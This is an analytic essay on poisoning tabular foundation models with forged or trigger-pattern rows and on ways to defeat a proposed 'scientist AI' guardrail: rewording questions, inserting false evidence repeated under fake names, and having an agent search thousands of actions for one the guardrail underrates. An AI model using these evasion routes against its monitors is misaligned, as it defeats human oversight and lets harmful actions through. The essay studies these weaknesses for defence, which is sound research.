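In this setting, ordinary least squares gives the exact Bayesian prediction as the label noise approaches zero, so comparing the transformers with it shows roughly how far correct inference would follow a corrupted example. The two predictions differed widely when the attack was designed against the transformer, but some of the transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares when the attack was designed against least squares. The transformers therefore seem to follow corrupted evidence partly as exact inference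 does, and also to make additional errors.

### A forged copy of the query row

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested newer networks, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, on 30 real data sets with two classes. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. They replace a random row of the context, which has at most 2,400 rows, with a copy of the query row that has the wrong label.

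One forged copy reversed 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's, on average over the data sets. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Performance on the other rows hardly changed, so someone monitoring overall accuracy would not notice the attack. As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copy with its true label, which reversed almost no correct predictions and corrected about 80% of the wrong ones.

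Models trained on the same poisoned table were also vulnerable. One forged copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's (another tree-based method), and only 1.8% of logistic regression's. Logistic regression was also the least accurate on clean data. A prior-fitted network differs mainly in timing. If it reads its context from a live database, a forged row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

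The forged copies affect the two networks differently. TabPFN-3.5 predicts by a weighted vote over the context's labels. In the predictions that flipped, one forged copy received 31% of the weight on average and also raised the weight of the genuine rows of the wrong class to 45%, about four times what it was before the attack. In TabICLv2, the copy turned the internal representation of the query row toward the average of the wrong class.

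Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, had found similar mechanisms in TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, a vote and a comparison with class averages. They used these mechanisms to design attacks on overall accuracy. Alparslan reports that flipping the labels of the rows TabPFNv2 attends to most lowers its accuracy by only a few percentage points. A forged row changes a prediction far more when it lies next to the query.

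### How far should a forged row move the answer?

Alparslan argues that the networks reason soundly from forged evidence. An exact Bayesian who assumed every row was genuine would also be misled by a forged copy, but the size of the error would depend on how reliable they thought the labels were.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant belongs to the class of people who default. Given the other rows in the table, the probability is 5%. An attacker then adds a copy of the applicant's row labelled "default". For a Bayesian who expects a share e of labels to be wrong, this row multiplies the odds of default by (1 − e)/e. With e = 10%, the odds rise from 5:95 to 45:95, a probability of 32%. Suppose also that the attack raises a network's estimate from 5% to 60%.

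| | 10% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer before the attack | 5% | 5% |
| Exact answer with one forged copy | 32% | 84% |
| Network's answer with one forged copy | 60% | 60% |
| Movement due to the forged evidence | +27 points | +79 points |
| Network error | +28 points | −24 points |

The attack looks equally successful in both columns. If 10% of labels are wrong, exact inference would still have predicted repayment, so the reversal is an error by the network. If only 1% are wrong, exact inference would also have reversed the prediction, and the network's prediction changed less than it should have.

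As evidence of sound inference, Alparslan reports that the prediction follows the label on the copy, that more copies have more effect, and that genuine duplicates of the query row counteract forged ones. Exact inference has all of these properties at any e below 50%, but a network that reacts twice as strongly as it should could have them too. The findings show that the response goes in the right direction, but its size could still be wrong.

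In Alparslan's averages, TabPFN-3.5's probability for the wrong label rose from 11% to about 77% in the predictions that flipped, and from 3% to about a third in those that held. An exact Bayesian who expected about 4% to 6% of labels to be wrong would respond in this way. That error rate is plausible for ordinary data, but the calculation is rough because it uses averages over rows grouped by whether the prediction flipped, and the error rate in each of the 30 data sets is unknown.

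More copies should not always count as more evidence. If their errors are independent and e = 10%, two copies raise the probability to 81% and five raise it to 99.97%. If the Bayesian instead thinks there is a 10% chance that one dishonest person wrote all the copies, the probability stays at 32% however many there are. The synthetic priors draw rows independently, so training does not teach the network to discount a group of suspicious rows.

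### Planted patterns and selected evidence

Nassiri and colleagues planted a pattern in the context instead of copying a particular query. They took 10 of 2,000 rows of network traffic, set a few columns to ten standard deviations above average, and labelled the rows harmless. When malicious traffic carried the same pattern, TabPFN-2.5 classified it as harmless 96% of the time and TabICL 99.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. Exact inference would probably follow the pattern too, because every row that carries it is labelled harmless.

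Wrong labels without a pattern did much less damage. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as harmless at a poisoning rate of 20%, TabPFN-2.5 remained 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2% on the same data. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's performance stayed stable as the share of mislabelled rows grew in synthetic tests. Tolerance of scattered mistakes is therefore little evidence that a model can withstand a few rows chosen by an attacker.

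Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. This is weak reassurance, because both data sets were easy enough for every model to reach about 99% accuracy. The test also covered only one way of choosing rows, and the attack aimed to lower overall accuracy rather than change a particular answer.

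### Checks and robust pretraining

Reweighting does little against forged rows, because it moves an answer toward the exact posterior for the supplied data, and a forged row distorts that posterior too. It also requires evaluating a likelihood, and the priors behind these networks usually only allow tables to be sampled.

A user can instead search the context for exact duplicates of each query row. In Alparslan's experiment, this search found every forged copy and raised a false alarm for 2% of ordinary test rows. An attacker could evade it by changing one column slightly, and Alparslan did not test such near-copies. Alparslan also recommends restricting who can write to the table and logging the context used for each prediction, so that investigators can find a forged row even after someone deletes it.

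Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor for a different problem, where query rows differ from the context in a way that harms accuracy. The monitor briefly retrains the final part of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on a new batch of queries while still predicting a small labelled set correctly. This retraining is easier when the batch is unlike the context. Because the monitor tests whole batches and treats the context as genuine, it would be unlikely to detect a single forged row.

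Training can also make a network more resistant to altered examples. Anwar and colleagues attacked the examples during training, using five gradient steps for each task, either from the start or in a shorter phase after ordinary training. The two schedules worked about equally well. Networks trained against three altered examples became much harder to steer with seven, especially when the attacks altered features. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly after training against altered features and moderately after training against altered labels.

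As with adversarial training of NPE networks, the prior now includes tampering, so the best network relies less on each example. The tests used linear regression without noise, and Anwar and colleagues warn that the results may differ on harder tasks. A prior for real tables would also have to specify how forgers behave, for example how many rows one person can write.

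## What follows when people or agents can craft the questions a scientist AI answers?

A prior-fitted network only predicts a row's label. The scientist AI would answer any question someone can write down, so the person or program asking would control nearly all of its input.

### One network for every question

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals and might pursue the wrong ones. One of its two parts, a world model, would generate cause-and-effect theories to explain the data collected so far and give each theory a posterior probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

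Given a question x and a possible answer y, an inference machine would then return the probability of y, averaged over the theories according to their posterior probabilities. TabPFN approximates the same kind of average for tables, and the inference machine would do so for statements in ordinary language. It would be an amortized inference network trained on synthetic questions that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the training methods they had in mind had been used only in narrow domains with short theories.

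Bengio and colleagues claim that every question has one correct probability, which the network would return if training reached the lowest possible loss. This matters for safety because a network that could choose among several equally good answers might choose one that influences events. The exception is a question with an impossible premise. The probability of y given a premise x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, so if x has probability zero, the result is undefined and training would not constrain the answer. They would have the system reject such questions.

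### Blocking actions that look harmful

The scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action violates some plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing language model to do this in the short term, and later training a scientist AI from scratch so that it does not learn to imitate people.

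An average over theories can understate a danger that only a few theories predict. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive more cautious limits on harm. Suppose three theories remain plausible, and an agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under this theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
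| C | 5% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is 3.6%. One of the cautious rules multiplies the two columns, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Here it picks C and returns 60%. If the data are independent draws from one fixed process, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm once enough data have arrived, but the proof gives no bound on how much data that takes.

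Another rule allows the process to change over time. It lists theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those above it. The limit is the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. The rule drops C and returns 2% when α = 0.1, but keeps C and returns 60% when α = 0.04.

The proof uses the fact that the chance of the true theory's posterior probability ever falling below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list, so the limit holds at every moment and for every action.

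Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random reward that depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. The 1,024 possible lists are equally likely, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. As α approached zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected any action, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

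Because the limit holds for all actions at once, an agent that searches through thousands of them still has at most a δ chance of finding an exception. But this guarantee requires the exact posterior over theories. In a real system, a neural network would have to estimate that posterior and find the most alarming credible theory for each action. An agent might learn to exploit loopholes in such a network, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

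In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. An attacker could stay below the threshold by spreading a harmful request over several questions. Ten answers that each add 0.2 to the log-odds would together raise the probability of harm from 1% to 6.9%. Bengio and colleagues note that individually acceptable answers could add up in this way, and that developers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

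### What a single correct answer settles

The attacks on inference networks do not undermine the claim that each question has one correct probability, because the exact posterior remains the training target however badly a network misses it. They also do not suggest that a scientist AI would develop goals of its own. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant readings, the spurious weights came from chance in the training data and served no purpose until an attacker exploited them.

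The attacks show that a finite network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on chosen inputs. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that confident errors become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the network converges to the exact posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it. They acknowledge that a network with finite training may remain overconfident on some rare questions. An attacker looks for those questions after training, so a distribution of questions fixed in advance does not describe what the attacker will ask.

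Their main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network that would cause serious harm even behind its guardrail. It states that

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with similar losses, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If a network had an independent 1% chance of making each error, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

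That calculation changes if the chatbot is looking for the errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of the harmful messages the chatbot could send at each point. A chatbot that keeps trying until one passes needs about 100 attempts per message, or a million attempts in all. This works even if the guardrail's errors are scattered at random, because the chatbot searches for them.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks on the network and misuse by people from the theorem. The inequality would still hold if the definition of a dangerous network included attackers, but many ordinary networks with scattered errors would then count as dangerous, and R would no longer be small.

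Someone who wants a particular answer can reword the question, supply false evidence, or search many possible actions for one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues have proposed defences relevant to each.

### Rewording the question

If two wordings of a question mean the same thing, they have the same exact posterior, so any difference between the network's answers is an error. This makes rewording easier to test than changes to a measurement, which may also change the exact posterior.

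In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current language models on questions with known correct probabilities. Many of the questions depend on something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. In that example, the model reads the source's record and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In separate calls, Potash also asks how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful or careless. Suppose the model answers 60%, 90% and 40%. The claim's probability should then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. If the model's direct answer was 80%, its answers are inconsistent by 0.54 in log-odds.

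Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. All figures in the table except the last column are in log-odds.

| Model | Average inconsistency | Variation of the inconsistency between wordings | Average error of the direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
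| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

Someone who can choose the wording can exploit this variation. If the correct probability is 10% and a model's answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.64 in log-odds, the lowest of 100 answers will typically be about 2.2%, or about 6.9% if the standard deviation is 0.16. These estimates assume independent, normally distributed errors. They probably overstate how much the direct answer varies, because the measured variation also includes changes in the model's other answers. But Potash fixed the three wordings in advance and did not look for harmful ones.

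A system could reduce the asker's influence by rewording each question several times and averaging its answers. This works when the errors differ from one wording to the next, as they mostly did for GLM. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but they also had larger inconsistencies that remained under every wording. After allowing for random variation, these persistent inconsistencies were 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and averaging more wordings would not remove them.

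Bengio and colleagues propose to address this by using more computation on each question. In the 2025 proposal, the system would generate explanations and arguments before assigning a probability. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant to the question, the network gives each a probability, and the system averages over them. Potash's decomposed answers are a simple version of this calculation.

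Potash's results give this approach mixed support. When the two answers disagreed by more than 0.5, the average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. A system could therefore use disagreement as a warning without knowing the correct answer. But on questions with large disagreements, the decomposed answer was more accurate than the direct answer for Gemini (average error 1.25 against 1.68) and less accurate for Claude Haiku (1.41 against 0.89). Longer reasoning did not make different models agree more, or make a single model more consistent across different wordings of a question. None of these models had the scientist AI's training, which penalises inconsistent probabilities.

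The extra computation also provides less protection than importance sampling does, because the network rates the explanations itself and there is no exact likelihood formula to check its ratings against. An attacker could look for a question on which the direct and decomposed answers are wrong in the same direction, or one for which the Explainer leaves out the explanation that involves harm. The second failure resembles that of the attacked network that returned only the low throw of the ball.

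Bengio and colleagues also raise the possibility that the system could repair a weakness while answering. It would generate explanations and synthetic examples around the suspicious question and use them to revise its estimate, which would be a form of adversarial training for a single question.

### Supplying false evidence

An asker can also include evidence that favours a particular answer. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the question includes the sentence "An independent laboratory found this to be safe." If the network treats the sentence as fact, its estimate of the harm may fall almost to zero. If it treats the sentence as something the asker wrote, the estimate should depend on how often people write such sentences about harmful actions. If they write them half as often about harmful actions as about safe ones, the probability of harm falls only to 5.3%.

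Bengio and colleagues would build this distinction into the training data by recording direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim by a named source at a particular time. "The laboratory found this to be safe" would become "the asker wrote that the laboratory found this to be safe." The network would separately estimate whether the claim is true. They expect this to give partial protection against instructions hidden in text and false records in the training data.

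This is a sensible response to false evidence, and exact inference would benefit from it. The network must still judge how much weight to give each claim. As with the forged table rows, it may mistake one person's work for independent evidence. If it did, and someone repeated the claim about the laboratory under ten false names, its estimate of the harm would fall to 0.01% when it should stay at 5.3%.

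The system also has to decide which statements are facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but do not yet supply an algorithm for it. They plan to classify statements as claims by default, which limits the damage from ordinary text, so an attacker would try to make a false statement look like a measurement or a program's output. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the step may make rare errors. Their analysis requires that nobody has chosen the training data to produce a harmful posterior, but it does not cover how to exclude that kind of attack.

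A question can also state a false premise openly. The correct answer to "If this compound is harmless, is it safe to release?" is a high probability, because the calculation takes the premise as given. The network is right to return it, but a reader or program that ignores the "if" will be misled. A guardrail should therefore build its own questions from the proposed action and not accept premises from the agent proposing it.

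In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested rejecting questions whose premises have a very small probability, especially if harm could result. Setting the threshold would be difficult, because ordinary details also make a premise improbable. A truthful description with 50 independent details, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A threshold low enough to accept long, accurate questions would also admit many false premises. The system would also need a network to estimate a premise's probability, and an attacker could target that estimate too.

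### Searching for an action the guardrail underrates

An agent may be able to get past a guardrail without rewording anything or lying. Suppose it can choose among 10,000 actions, each with a true 10% chance of causing harm. The guardrail estimates each chance with an independent, normally distributed error in log-odds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. The lowest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −3.85, so the lowest estimate has log-odds of about −6.05, or a probability of 0.24%. If the guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 1%, it will approve about 82 of the 10,000. The agent needs only one, which it could find after about 120 attempts on average.

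| Number of actions tried | Lowest estimate, error of 0.5 | Lowest estimate, error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.43% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.24% |

Halving the error to a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the chance that even one of the 10,000 actions gets an estimate below 1% to only 0.8%. Potash's average errors of 0.34 to 0.73 would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.43 to 0.92 if the errors were normal, so the better models would be fairly safe in this example but the worst would not. However, the questions in that test had correct probabilities between 10% and 90%, and a guardrail has to distinguish much smaller risks.

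Assuming independent normal errors could make the estimated risk too high or too low. Similar actions probably receive similar errors, so 10,000 variations on one plan may offer far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a large error. But extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution implies. An agent can also learn from the guardrail's earlier answers and search more efficiently than by trying actions at random, just as PGD causes larger errors than random noise.

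Averaging over more explanations helps only if their errors differ. Suppose the guardrail averages the log-odds from 16 explanations, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate for the 10,000 actions rises from 0.24% to 4.1%, and the 1% threshold blocks nearly all of them. If half of the error variance is shared by all 16, the lowest estimate is 0.67%, and some harmful actions still get through. Some shared error is likely when one network rates all the explanations.

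Bengio and colleagues also propose more caution when estimates disagree. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would calculate a confidence interval for each estimate and require a lower estimated risk when the interval was wide. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes replacing the single harm probability with a range and basing the decision on the top of that range. The system could then release an answer, withhold it, or defer the decision.

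A stricter threshold blocks more harmless actions. In the example with an error of 1, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.24% would still leave the agent a nearly even chance of finding a harmful action that passes. The guardrail would also wrongly block nearly 20% of actions with a true risk of only 0.1%, up from about 1%.

A confidence interval would avoid some of this loss if it were wide only where the network is unreliable. But an interval computed from the same network may fail under attack, as the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian classifiers did. Withholding an answer can also cause harm, for example when a doctor needs an urgent warning. Bengio and colleagues (2026) restrict their analysis to cases where withholding is the safer choice.

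Other safeguards can reduce the dependence on one estimate. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the scientist AI as one part of a larger system with several overlapping guardrails. If two guardrails make independent errors of the size assumed here, about 0.7 of the 10,000 actions will pass both on average, compared with 82 for one. The agent would still have about a 49% chance of finding at least one action that passes both. A second copy of the same network would add much less protection, because it would repeat many of the errors. Limiting how many actions an agent may submit would also reduce its chance of finding one.

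A guardrail that averages exactly over theories can still fail if the agent has better information. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the guardrail cannot tell which, so it correctly gives each a 0.5% chance of being harmful and approves them all. An agent that can identify the five can choose one every time. This is why Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The more cautious rules from 2024 could block these actions if a credible theory identified them as harmful, but they might block the other 995 too.

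### How far the attack results carry over

The attacks on images, voltage traces and tables limited the size of the change to the input. Text has no equally natural limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewrite may leave it unchanged. Perturbation budgets, Lipschitz bounds and the Fisher information with respect to the input therefore do not transfer directly to questions in ordinary language. A tester has to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, or use questions with computable answers, as Potash did.

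The networks that researchers attacked were small and specialised, and many had learned only a single simulator. A scientist AI would be far larger and would train on many kinds of questions, with an objective that rewards consistency between them. That could remove some of the errors that attackers exploited. But it would also have to answer a far wider range of questions, so attackers could search more questions for the remaining errors.

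Large language models provide some evidence that size alone does not protect a network from adversarial inputs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people had used optimised prompts to make such models produce harmful text, and noted in 2026 that malicious users could still obtain dangerous knowledge despite safety training and guardrails. These attackers wanted forbidden text, not a false probability. But a guardrail also makes a yes-or-no decision, so an attacker only has to lower its estimate of harm enough to fall below the threshold.
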